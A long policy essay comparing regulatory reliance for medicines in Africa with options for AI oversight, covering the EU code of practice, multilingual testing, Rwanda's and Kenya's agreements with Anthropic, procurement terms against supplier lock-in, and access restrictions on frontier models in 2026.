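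## Medicines approval by reliance and joint review

Something like the purchasing pool that AI would need already exists for medicines. United Nations agencies and donors buy medicines for poorer countries, and manufacturers accept inspection because they want those orders. National regulators use the inspectors' findings when deciding which medicines to approve.

Many of these regulators could not do all the work themselves. *A rapid assessment of the National Regulatory Systems for medical products*, a survey of southern Africa, found that the average regulator received 474 applications in 2016–2017 and registered 289 medicines, which allowed them to be sold in the country. Registration took about 501 days on average. Regulators in the region also struggled to keep staff and lacked the skills to assess some types of product, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness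 and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*.

### From the factory to a national decision

The World Health Organization (WHO) checks medicines for these countries through a programme called prequalification. A medicine goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer sends WHO a dossier, the file of data on the medicine's quality, safety and effects.
2. A dedicated WHO team evaluates the dossier and inspects the factory, along with any outside research company that ran studies for the manufacturer.
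3. If the medicine passes, the manufacturer can offer it in international tenders.
4. The manufacturer can then ask a country to use WHO's collaborative registration procedure. It normally gives the national regulator the same dossier that WHO approved.
5. If the regulator agrees, it gets access to WHO's assessment reports and inspection findings, so it need not repeat the full assessment or visit the factory.
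6. The regulator decides within 90 days of getting access and tells WHO and the manufacturer within another 30. These deadlines come from *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*.

WHO cannot fine a manufacturer or close its factory, but a company that refuses inspection risks losing buyers' tenders. Clothing brands put similar pressure on their suppliers in Bangladesh.

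Prequalified medicines seem to be better quality. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 others. A later comparison of medicines containing artemisinin, a malaria drug, found that prequalified products had a tenth of the odds of being poor quality. If one in five other products were poor quality, for example, about one in forty prequalified ones would be. Neither comparison shows how much of the difference WHO's checks caused, because careful manufacturers were probably more likely to apply for prequalification.

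Zimbabwe and nine other countries began piloting collaborative registration in 2012. By 2018, 36 countries and the Caribbean Community, a group of 15 nations, were taking part, and the procedure had produced 403 registrations since 2013. These figures come from *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030*, written by employees of the Gates Foundation. They average about eleven registrations per participant, counting the Caribbean Community as one. One southern African regulator received more than forty times that many applications in the 2016–2017 survey period alone. The procedure therefore helps with a small group of important medicines but leaves regulators with most of their ordinary work.

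### Reliance is not automatic recognition

Under automatic recognition, one authority's approval is legally valid in another country, as a central European Union approval is in every member state. Under reliance, the national regulator can still refuse the medicine, or approve it with a different label or for a narrower group of patients.

Zimbabwe relied on WHO's work when it approved two products that prevent HIV infection, a vaginal ring containing dapivirine and a long-acting injection of cabotegravir. *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* describes prequalification as instrumental in the speed of the review. Zimbabwean officials had also joined WHO's dossier assessments and factory inspections, which helped train them in the work they relied on WHO to do. Critics of private customs inspectors, by contrast, accused them of replacing a state's skills.

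A regulator can also rely on another for just part of its work, such as factory inspections. Uganda used to inspect every manufacturer that wanted to sell there, wherever its factory was. Since 2016 it has reviewed documents instead when the factory is in a country with a well-established regulator. But this change is likely to cover few products. *Registration and local production of essential medicines in Uganda* reports that India made 60% of the medicines on Uganda's 2012 register, while only about 20% came from countries that had well-established regulators or belonged to an international inspection scheme. Reliance saves little work if the trusted regulators do not oversee the firms that supply the country.

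Countries that keep the final decision can delay a medicine that others have already cleared. Automatic recognition would remove that delay, but it would bind each country to the first reviewer's mistakes. In either system, one bad assessment can affect many countries, and a relying regulator needs at least enough expertise to recognize when a report doesn't apply to its own population.

### Joint review in southern Africa

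Regulators can also share the first review of a medicine. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia held the first meeting of ZaZiBoNa, a joint review scheme named after the first two letters of each country's name, in October 2013 with support from WHO's prequalification team. The regional bloc, the Southern African Development Community (SADC), had already agreed to cooperate on registering medicines under a health protocol that took effect in 2004, according to *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa*.

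A manufacturer applies to at least two countries at once and pays a separate fee to each. A lead assessor, called the rapporteur, and a co-rapporteur review the dossier. Assessors from all the active member countries then discuss the rapporteurs' report and agree on a recommendation and a single list of questions for the manufacturer. Each country decides for itself whether to approve the medicine, because the region has no law allowing central approval.

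All 16 SADC countries now belong, but *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* counts only nine as active members. To be active, a country must be able to assess dossiers and inspect factories. The other seven, which presumably include those with the weakest regulators, can contribute less and may learn less from the work.

By December 2021, ZaZiBoNa had assessed 333 dossiers, with a median of 12 months to a recommendation, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*. The regional average of 501 days, or about 16 months, is not directly comparable because it measures the time to registration, and each country still has to act on a ZaZiBoNa recommendation. The joint process handles only about 40 dossiers a year for the whole region.

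Much of the remaining delay is administrative. *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices of Countries* explains that although the assessors agree on one list of questions, national regulators send it to the manufacturer at different times. The manufacturer then receives their decisions at different times too, and loses the chance to enter several markets at once. ZaZiBoNa has no legal authority to make a slow regulator act faster.

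### The African Medicines Agency in 2026

The African Union created the African Medicines Agency by treaty in 2019 to coordinate this kind of work across the continent. Rwanda won the right to host it in 2022, and the agency opened its headquarters in Kigali in November 2024. Sabiiti (2025), in *Kagame, AMA Officials Review Progress to Accelerate Agency's Full Activation*, reports that member states appointed its first director-general, the Ghanaian regulator Delese Mimi Darko, in June 2025. The agency began operating that October.

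On 26 October 2026 the African Medicines Agency inaugurated seven expert committees on subjects such as vaccines, clinical trials and medical devices. Their work includes evaluating data, inspecting factories and writing recommendations for national regulators, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). The agency also opened one hub to train regulators and another to advise manufacturers and researchers. National authorities remain responsible for authorising medicines, according to the agency's announcement (African Medicines Agency, 2026).

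It is too early to judge the agency by its approval times. The agency took six years to open and another year to appoint its scientific committees, although governments had agreed on its purpose from the start. There is certainly demand for its work. Africa imports more than 70% of its medicines, and a product that has passed a rigorous assessment in one African country may still face a separate process in the next (KT Press, *From Kigali, Africa Moves to Break Down Barriers to Medicines Regulation*, 2026).

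### Where borrowed approval falls short

A first reviewer may not have considered the conditions in which patients elsewhere will use a medicine. A tablet that keeps well in a European pharmacy may degrade in a hot, humid clinic, and a drug's risks may differ where many patients also have malaria or HIV. Since 2004, the European Medicines Agency has addressed this problem by working with WHO and regulators from the target countries, who know the local diseases, when it gives scientific opinions on medicines for use outside the EU. The relying countries can therefore influence the assessment before it is finished.

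Money is another weakness. Prequalification has long lacked stable funding. Manufacturers apply mainly to gain access to tenders, so if donors bought fewer medicines, manufacturers would have less reason to apply and national regulators would have fewer WHO reports to rely on. National fees can also discourage further integration, since a regulator that earns money from each application may be reluctant to let a regional office handle applications instead.

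Regulators also cannot tell from an approval what happens to a medicine afterwards. Southern African regulators often have some system for tracking side effects and testing quality, but they may not take enough samples. The high failure rate among medicines without prequalification in the 2008 survey suggests that bad products were getting past them. Falsified medicines are even harder to detect, because they carry the name of an approved product and further review of that product's dossier will not reveal the fake. The African Medicines Agency has made falsified medicines one of its priorities.

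### What reliance on another AI regulator would require

Frontier AI's closest equivalent to a dossier is the Model Report that developers prepare under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The chapter will probably apply to between 5 and 15 companies worldwide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Those that sign commit to assessing a model's risks before release, documenting the results and reporting serious incidents.

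However, a Model Report is the developer's own account, like the submission a drug manufacturer sends to WHO. National medicines regulators rely on the assessment WHO writes after checking that submission. The European AI Office would be the natural reference regulator for AI. It is part of the European Commission, which from 2 August 2026 can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But the EU does not approve each model before release, so there may be no official assessment for another country to read.

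Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, proposes adding a standard summary to the developers' reports, covering the model version tested, the access evaluators had, the methods and statistics they used, and the hazards they looked for. A regulator in another country could then decide whether the evaluation was good enough for its own purposes without repeating it. Governments would need to agree only on what a report must contain, which is much easier than agreeing to accept each other's approvals. However, his examples are regulators in Tokyo and Canberra, and a state with no AI specialists would still need help interpreting the summary.

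AI developers also have less incentive than drug companies to share documents. A drug company lets WHO share its assessment of a medicine because the company cannot sell the medicine until the national regulator registers it, and sharing gets it to market sooner. Most countries do not require anyone to register a general-purpose AI model, so they have no approval to speed up in return for documents. A small state could create a limited version of this incentive by letting its ministries buy only models that come with the European report. The developer might still object to sharing the report's confidential parts.

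#### The approved batch

A country that relies on WHO's assessment of a medicine needs to know that the tablets it imports are the product WHO assessed. The shared dossier and the factory inspection help establish this. The developer of a hosted AI model can change it overnight without changing its name, and the country may not notice.

European law is only a partial guide to when a changed model becomes a new one. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a company that modifies somebody else's model may take on a provider's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This test is used to assign responsibility, whereas a hospital is concerned with how well the model works after an update. An update too small to affect systemic risk could still make the model worse at answering questions about children's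 doses.

A relying state could ask for a fixed version of a model, with notice before the developer changes or withdraws it. This resembles approving a batch of medicine, but a fixed model may miss later security fixes, a drawback that medicines mostly lack. For an open-weight model, the state could keep its own copy and record exactly which version the evaluators tested.

#### Languages nobody tested

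Suppose that a European evaluator finds harmful answers to 1% of medical questions in English, but the model gives harmful answers 10% of the time in a language that the evaluator did not test. In a country where 70% of questions are in that language, the overall rate is

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%

The European result would be accurate but a poor guide to what users in that country experience. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* calls for tests in at least 25 African languages as part of an early warning system.

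A state could fill this gap without repeating the whole evaluation. If speakers of a language check the answers to 300 typical questions and find none harmful, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below 1%. A model with a 1% rate would give no harmful answers to 300 questions only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At two minutes per answer, checking one language would take ten hours, and checking 25 would take 250.

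Repeating the 25-language test for weekly updates would take 13,000 hours a year, enough to occupy about seven people full-time, so countries that share languages would have good reason to divide the work. The test also detects only fairly common failures. A 300-question test will almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, so a small state would have to rely on a better-equipped evaluator to look for such rare harms.

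Some harms come from how an institution uses a model. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that many of the harms Africans experience arise between AI systems, the institutions that deploy them and the societies that receive them, while most international work focuses on the models' capabilities. A model that usually answers nurses' questions correctly may still be dangerous in a clinic where nobody has time to check its answers. The relying state has to assess these local conditions itself, as it does when a medicine needs refrigeration.

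### Whether the EU's code protects users elsewhere

A country might benefit from European rules even if its officials never read a European report. Researchers call this the Brussels effect. It can happen when other governments copy an EU law or when companies apply the EU's requirements to products they sell everywhere.

Few governments have copied the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identifies Peru as the exception and lists only Canada and Brazil as drafting similar frameworks. However, Kenya, Nigeria and Chile also have bills that would place demanding duties on developers. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) doubts that the law will become a global standard. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with an alternative in which the EU's approach is one among several and governments learn from each other.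 Reliance would fit that alternative well, because a country can use a European evaluation without adopting European law.

The effect on companies matters more here because it could protect people in countries that have no AI law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought this effect particularly likely for large American technology companies whose systems the EU classes as high-risk. Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* argues that most companies will comply everywhere because this costs less than running two compliance processes and perhaps training two models.

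Joel Christoph questioned this reasoning in an April 2026 essay, which Schwab and colleagues summarise. He expects developers to reserve full documentation for Europe, and contrasts the AI Act with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, after which they had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries.

Marie Iradukunda of the ILINA Program had argued the opposite in October 2025, reasoning that the code's safety measures are built into the model and so reach users everywhere.

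Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, which the code's safety chapter covers, so the two disagree less than they seem to. He accepts that reducing these models' risks may eventually require changing the models themselves, and that European rules could then influence developers everywhere if the EU specifies them early enough. The remaining question is how many of the safeguards are inside the model.

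Some AI safeguards are the same in every country. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, the training affects every user, and removing it for one country would cost money and gain the developer almost nothing. Other safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers and staff who investigate suspicious accounts, and developers can vary these by country or customer. A developer would have little reason to switch off a working filter in Kenya, but it might never pay to make the filter work well in Swahili.

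The code also concentrates on certain dangers. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists four that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories are also expected to look for other systemic risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Iradukunda's argument is strongest for the four listed dangers and much weaker for harms such as bad medical advice given to a patient in a language that the developer barely tested.

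Christoph's argument is strongest on access to information. Signatories promise to keep documentation for models they distribute in the EU, but this does not oblige them to show it to a Kenyan regulator. The standard summary he proposed in February would make the documentation easier to share but would not give the regulator a right to receive it.

Either way, countries outside the EU would depend on decisions they do not control. ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* warns that the EU's November 2025 proposal to postpone large parts of the AI Act raised doubts about the Act's usefulness to African countries hoping to align with it. Iradukunda herself thinks the AI Office has too few resources for its job, which could leave developers to lead the code's implementation.

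She also suggests that a country outside the EU could act against a harmful model by keeping its own database of serious incidents, using the code's categories of harm, and sharing it with the AI Office. The office could then investigate and require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The country would be doing the kind of monitoring that medicines need after approval, while relying on the EU for enforcement. A fix to the model could reach users everywhere, but withdrawal from Europe would not remove the model from the country that reported the problem. Iradukunda warns that the better-resourced partner in such arrangements tends to set the agenda and the methods.

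The country would first need a way to collect reports. Iradukunda wrote about this need again in August 2026 in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, after a series of AI incidents that included severe cyberattacks by groups of AI agents. Kenya's government promised a reporting channel in its national AI strategy but had not set one up as of the summer of 2026.

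## Rwanda's and Kenya's agreements with Anthropic

A government can also deal directly with a developer instead of relying on another regulator's work. Rwanda and Kenya both signed agreements with Anthropic in 2026, seven months apart. The agreements mainly provide for use of the company's Claude models. Kenya's also covers safety and evaluation, but neither government has announced a right to inspect a model or the company's records.

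### What Rwanda gets

Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding in February 2026. It was Anthropic's first with an African government to cover several sectors. Anthropic announced support in three areas:

- In health, the company will help the ministry with its plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths.
- Government software teams will get Claude and Claude Code, a programming tool, along with training and credits that let their own software use the models.
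- In education, the memorandum takes in an earlier agreement that included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for teachers, AI training for public servants and a learning assistant for students in eight African countries.

Rwanda contributes the institutions and staff that will use these tools. Neither side announced a payment, but Anthropic gains users and experience in public services, and the work could lead to paid contracts.

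*Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?* (Sofi, 2026) describes the memorandum as non-binding. *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future — or its dependence?* (Harris, 2026) reported in March that the memorandum's details had not been shared. The public announcements do not mention testing by Rwanda, incident reporting or inspection.

iAfrica's *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership* gives figures on the education work from the partners, who include ALX, a technology training company. More than 200,000 ALX students could use the learning assistant, but only about 22,900 did in the first year, averaging three conversations each. Of the first 146 Rwandan teachers to take the training course, 85% finished it. The partners have not published data on whether anyone learned more, although Rwanda plans to use the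 findings in its national policy on AI in education.

### What Kenya's declaration covers

Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic in New York on 22 September 2026, about three months after its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, opened talks with the company. According to Nyambura's *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*, the declaration covers AI skills, research, safety (including evaluation) and public-sector applications. The two sides also plan to work on education and health.

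Whitehead (2026) reports in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that the announcement included no funding, computing power, specific tools or timetable. The next phase is supposed to bring pilots, research and training programmes with Kenyan institutions. Kenya has therefore stated what it wants to do with Anthropic but has so far secured less practical help than Rwanda.

The declaration includes some legal safeguards. According to Pulse Kenya's *Kenya signs AI deal with Anthropic as Ruto leads UN delegation* (2026), Kenyan law, including its rules on data protection and cybersecurity, will govern any future programme that involves access. Kenya also keeps authority over its public data. These provisions mostly restate what Kenyan law would require anyway, but they may make it harder for Anthropic to argue later that its own standard terms should apply.

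The evaluation part of Kenya's agreement is the most unusual and the vaguest. In Radio Generation's *Kenya, Anthropic deepen responsible AI collaboration* (2026), Thigo says the partnership will strengthen Kenya's capacity "to participate in the evaluation and governance of these technologies". That could mean testing a model before release or sending a few officials on a course. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI institutes and could bring in expertise from other members. But the Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry will coordinate the partnership, and neither is a technical regulator.

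### How the agreements do on the four tasks

| Task | Rwanda | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | No duty on Anthropic announced | No duty on Anthropic announced, though the safety work could include exchanges |
| Testing | No role for Rwanda announced | One of the four areas, but with no model, test or date |
| Setting conditions | No conditions on the models announced | Future programmes must follow Kenyan law |
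| Enforcing conditions | Nothing announced, in a non-binding memorandum | No new penalty announced, so Kenya would rely on its existing laws |

Rwanda may be better equipped to test AI tools than its agreement suggests. It opened a National Health Intelligence Centre in April 2025, and allAfrica's *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* lists "validation and evaluation" among the four functions of the centre's AI lab. The lab could check Claude-based tools before nurses use them, whether or not the memorandum provides for it, but it could not examine Anthropic's training records or find out about incidents elsewhere.

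### The Kenyan influence operation

Days before Kenya signed, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes a political influence operation in Kenya. A user had Claude write tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. The user also promoted Kenyan shops in the same way.

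Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it. It found no evidence of government involvement but thought the operation was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. The tweets had not spread beyond a network of fake accounts and local influencers, so they probably did little harm.

Even so, the case shows how much a government depends on developers for this kind of information. Kenyan officials could have read the tweets and perhaps guessed that somebody was coordinating them, but they would have needed Anthropic's records to learn that one user had produced them with Claude and what instructions that user gave. Anthropic began its investigation after OpenAI tipped it off about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, so two American companies had evidence of the campaign before the Kenyan public did.

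Anthropic says that it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, but its account of the Kenyan case does not mention notifying any Kenyan authority. The publication covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the public may have waited between a few weeks and about nine months to learn of the case. It includes only a selection of the "most notable and novel" cases, so Kenyans cannot tell from it how many others there were. The AI Incident Database records an earlier Anthropic disclosure about a different influence service, which had also promoted political figures in Kenya.

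A duty to notify the government would help only if officials were willing to act. In this case the tweets supported the government, so officials might have preferred to keep quiet. Governments can also be responsible for misuse. In another case Anthropic disclosed, a consultant working for Mali's national security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on every mobile network in the country. It would be safer for a developer to notify an independent body, such as an electoral commission or data protection authority, and to publish the case after a fixed period.

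### Critics of the agreements

Sofi mainly objects that Rwanda's memorandum binds nobody but may still create a dependence that is hard to undo. No parliament, international body or civil-society group had to review it before the parties signed. Sofi asks who could object if Anthropic retired a model, raised its prices or changed how it handled data. By contrast, when drug companies run clinical trials with a health ministry, review boards protect patients who have no say in the contract.

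Sofi also compares the agreement with the commercial deals through which the Chinese company Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G network. Some governments now find switching suppliers too expensive and politically difficult. The comparison is imperfect because a ministry can change an AI model without replacing thousands of radio masts, but it would still have to change the software and working habits built around the model.

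Outsiders may have had some way to review the agreement through the courts. Kenya's courts have examined a comparable deal, a five-year health agreement with the United States worth about $2.5 billion. A consumer group and a senator argued that its provisions on health data violated the constitution and that the government had not consulted the public. The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026) reports that the High Court froze the health deal in December 2025. The Court of Appeal lifted the freeze in October 2026 but had yet to hear the appeal. Challenging a non-binding memorandum would be much harder, especially if nobody outside the two parties had read it.

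*Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026) focuses on cost and compares AI credits to tied aid, which a recipient must spend on the donor country's own goods and services. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimates that tying aid can raise the cost of a project by 15% to 30%. George argues that AI credits can have a similar effect because they work with only one supplier, even though no contract forbids the ministry from switching. She points out that the Rwandan announcement does not explain how the agreement handles data, prices after the credits run out, or exit.

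Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, was blunter in Harris's article, calling the announcement "a nice way to put market capture". He would rather see companies invest in local computing capacity and in systems that African governments can run themselves. Alayande recognises that Rwanda could not quickly build a frontier model this way, but it could run smaller ones.

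### Replies from the governments and the company

The best reply is that Rwanda needs the help now. It has about one health worker per 1,000 patients, which George notes is less than a quarter of the World Health Organization's threshold for a shortage. A tool that helps a nurse keep records or make a diagnosis could be valuable well before anyone writes an ideal contract. Sofi and George both accept that such partnerships could do real good.

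In *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI for health*, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation promises "strong country ownership" and lasting skills. Anthropic likewise emphasises "local autonomy". Elizabeth Kelly, who leads its public benefit work, says that training will let teachers, health workers and public servants use AI safely and independently. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Harris that the agreement was a positive step for African capacity, but warned Rwanda to make sure Anthropic did not misuse the country's data.

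Training could support either side's argument. Officials who learn to check an AI model's answers can use that skill with any supplier, while those who learn only Claude Code's commands will find them less useful elsewhere. Neither government has published a syllabus, so it is hard to judge how much of the training is general.

Kenya's government can also point out that it deals with several companies. Citizen Digital's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* describes its efforts to attract them, and Whitehead names OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral as other suppliers. iAfrica reports that Kenya's draft AI policy, like those of Nigeria and Egypt, treats dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty.

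Having several suppliers protects a country less than it might seem. If the health ministry builds its services on Claude and the education ministry uses Google's Gemini, each ministry still depends on one supplier. The health ministry is protected only if it has tested a second model on its own work and could start using it quickly.

### OpenAI's and Google's agreements

Other developers offer lower-income governments similar help. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon1000, which commits $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Google signed a partnership with the African Union Commission in February to develop the continent's digital capacity and "sovereign AI", according to Techpoint Africa's *Who controls AI systems once governments adopt them?*.

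These arrangements also offer technology and skills rather than oversight. Unlike them, Horizon1000 involves a foundation, which could help a weak state because a large funder can ask for terms that a ministry might not get. The Gates Foundation has done this with Anthropic in a four-year, $200 million partnership, half of which is Claude credits and technical support from the company. The two plan to release datasets for African languages openly. Other developers could use these to improve their own models in those languages, which would give governments more choice. George reports that a foundation director told Reuters that governments' fears of being locked in to one supplier had influenced the focus on public goods.

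### How a ministry becomes dependent

A ministry can come to depend on one model without anyone deciding that it should. Free credits make that model the obvious choice for a pilot. Staff learn how to phrase requests for it and what mistakes to look out for. Programmers then connect it to patient records or tax forms, and managers reorganise the work around it. By the time the credits run out, the ministry would have to retrain staff, rewrite software and repeat its safety checks to switch to another model.

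In symbols, switching saves the ministry money only if

(P − A) × T > K

where P is the yearly price of the current model, A is the yearly price of an equally good alternative, T is the number of years the ministry expects to use it, and K is the one-off cost of switching. The table uses invented figures. Retraining costs $500 per person, adapting and re-testing a tool costs $20,000, and the ministry is planning four years ahead.

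| Invented figures | After the pilot | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Staff to retrain | 40 | 400 |
| Tools to adapt | 2 | 30 |
| Cost of switching (K) | $60,000 | $800,000 |
| Extra yearly price the ministry would put up with | $15,000 | $200,000 |

The supplier can therefore charge much more after three years, even if its model is no better than a competitor's. The ministry may still have been right to accept the credits. If the alternative would have cost $300,000 a year, three free years saved $900,000, which is $100,000 more than the $800,000 cost of switching. But the ministry needs that $800,000 when the credits end, and a government that accepted free tools because it was short of money may not have it.

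Rich governments can get into the same position. The US Department of Health and Human Services gave its staff Claude in December 2025, after Anthropic offered it to federal agencies for $1 a year. That offer was due to end on 31 October 2026, and the department planned to award Anthropic a temporary contract without competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* reports that the department justified this by saying only Claude could meet its needs. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, thought this looked like an admission of dependence. She also doubted that only one company could provide the fairly general chatbot services the department described.

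However, the Food and Drug Administration, part of the same department, had begun moving its own chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier that year, after the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products across the government. An agency can evidently switch when it has to. A ministry with fewer programmers would probably take longer, and its services might suffer in the meantime.

### Contract terms that could add oversight

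Governments can partly regulate AI through the terms on which they buy it. Techpoint Africa argues that procurement may be the most effective way for many African governments to govern AI in the near term, and notes that US agencies already use contracts to set disclosure and auditing requirements. A ministry does not need a new law to set such requirements, and it already has to decide what to buy.

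Even a government that cannot threaten a developer has some influence, because the developer wants a foothold in the country. The government's bargaining power is greatest before its staff come to rely on the product. *The ESRI Trap*, a commentary on mapping software by abhaskjha, argues that governments often miss that moment. Officials discuss what a product can do, while the clauses on moving data and leaving the supplier are left in an appendix.

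The table lists six kinds of terms that would be especially useful. The deadlines are illustrative, and the last column gives the closest example from the agreements described so far.

| Term | What a ministry could ask for | Closest known example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | An independent verifier may examine the tools in use and the developer's records about them | None announced in the agreements with AI developers |
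| Incident notice | Notice within 72 hours of serious misuse, a break-in or a dangerous fault affecting the country | Singapore's memorandum includes incident response as a topic for exchanges, with no reported deadline |
| Notice of model changes | Ninety days' warning before the developer changes or retires a model, with a fixed version available until then | None announced |
| Data terms | Limits on where data goes and whether the developer may train on it, with deletion at the end | Kenya's declaration applies Kenyan data protection law to future programmes |
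| Publication | The full contract, test results and yearly figures on misuse | Australia published the text of its memorandum, and the Gates Foundation and Anthropic plan to release language datasets |
| Exit | A price for the period after the credits, data in a form other suppliers can use, and help with moving | None announced |

Audit rights, incident notice and publication would give the state information that the Rwandan and Kenyan announcements do not promise. An incident clause would have to cover misuse by anyone in the country. An ordinary customer was behind the Kenyan tweets, so a clause limited to government accounts would have missed the operation. The clause would also bind only the developer that signed it, so an agreement with Anthropic would not have required OpenAI, which first noticed the operation, to report it.

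With 90 days' warning of a model change, a ministry could repeat its tests in Kinyarwanda or Swahili before nurses began using the new version. If the answers got worse, the ministry could keep using the old version while the developer worked on the problem.

The ministry could also make payment depend on such tests. Nigeria's government relied on such a clause when a software supplier, European Dynamics UK, sued it. The government argued that under the contract, the supplier had not delivered the work until the software passed a user acceptance test. Harris reports that Nigeria won. An AI contract could require a similar test in local languages and repeat it after every major update.

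Exit terms reduce K, the cost of switching. Suppose the ministry in the earlier example kept its instructions, test questions and records in a form that other models could use, and this cut the cost of adapting each tool from $20,000 to $5,000. K would fall from $800,000 to $350,000. The supplier could then charge $87,500 a year more than a competitor, instead of $200,000, before it became worthwhile for the ministry to switch.

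A government's threat to leave a supplier is more believable if it has a fallback. In *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, Vota (2026) recommends that African countries use foreign frontier models but run essential services on smaller models that they have downloaded. Nobody abroad can switch these off, whereas one of Anthropic's models was switched off under a US order in June 2026. One candidate is InkubaLM, a model with 400 million parameters that the African company Lelapa AI trained for five African languages. A model this small could not replace Claude in most tasks, but it might keep a narrow service running while a ministry changed supplier, though the ministry would have to test it for that job first.

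All of these terms are hard to enforce when the service is free, because the ministry has no payment to withhold. A non-binding memorandum also doesn't legally oblige anyone to follow them. The ministry could put them in the paid contract that follows the credits and agree not to build essential services on the model until that contract is signed. Where a foundation or development bank is paying, it could make its funding conditional on the terms.

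Even a good contract would mostly cover the tools the government uses. A developer is unlikely to let a small customer inspect its unreleased models, since Singapore, which had far more to offer, got no priority access to them. The terms would help a health ministry find out whether a model had become worse at answering questions about malaria, but not whether the developer's next model could help somebody build a weapon.

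Drafting and negotiating such terms takes lawyers and technical staff, whom the weakest ministries lack. Sofi wants the African Union to apply its work on AI governance to commercial partnerships, including standard terms on retired models and stable prices. A small ministry could then ask for terms the developer had already seen elsewhere, which might make them easier to insist on. The African Union could begin with its own partnership with Google.

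## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A contract with a developer does not bind the developer's home government. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched both off for every customer worldwide, and access returned on 1 July. For two months before the order, Anthropic itself had been choosing which organisations could use an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

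### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, so it did not release the model to the public. Instead it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the scheme on 7 April and names eleven partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

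A commentary in UN Today objects that a private company made this choice with no government mandate or international oversight. The US government had some part in it, since Anthropic worked with officials for several weeks before expanding the scheme. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, on a "very careful, deliberate approach to managing the release of our most advanced models".

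Financial authorities reacted quickly. Worry about the model dominated the April meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Retail Banker International reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, asked Anthropic to brief the board, which brings together finance officials from the G20 economies. Germany's central bank publicly urged the European Union to demand access, The Next Web reports, because European banks could not otherwise test their defences against an attacker who had the model. By 26 April, an anonymous source had told Reuters that European banks would get access within days or weeks (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

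On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of fourteen countries that the Financial Times got from one source. Thirteen are rich: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight in western Europe. The other is India, a lower-middle-income country with an enormous market. The list is at least two countries short of Anthropic's total, so it may omit a poorer state, but none appears in the public record.

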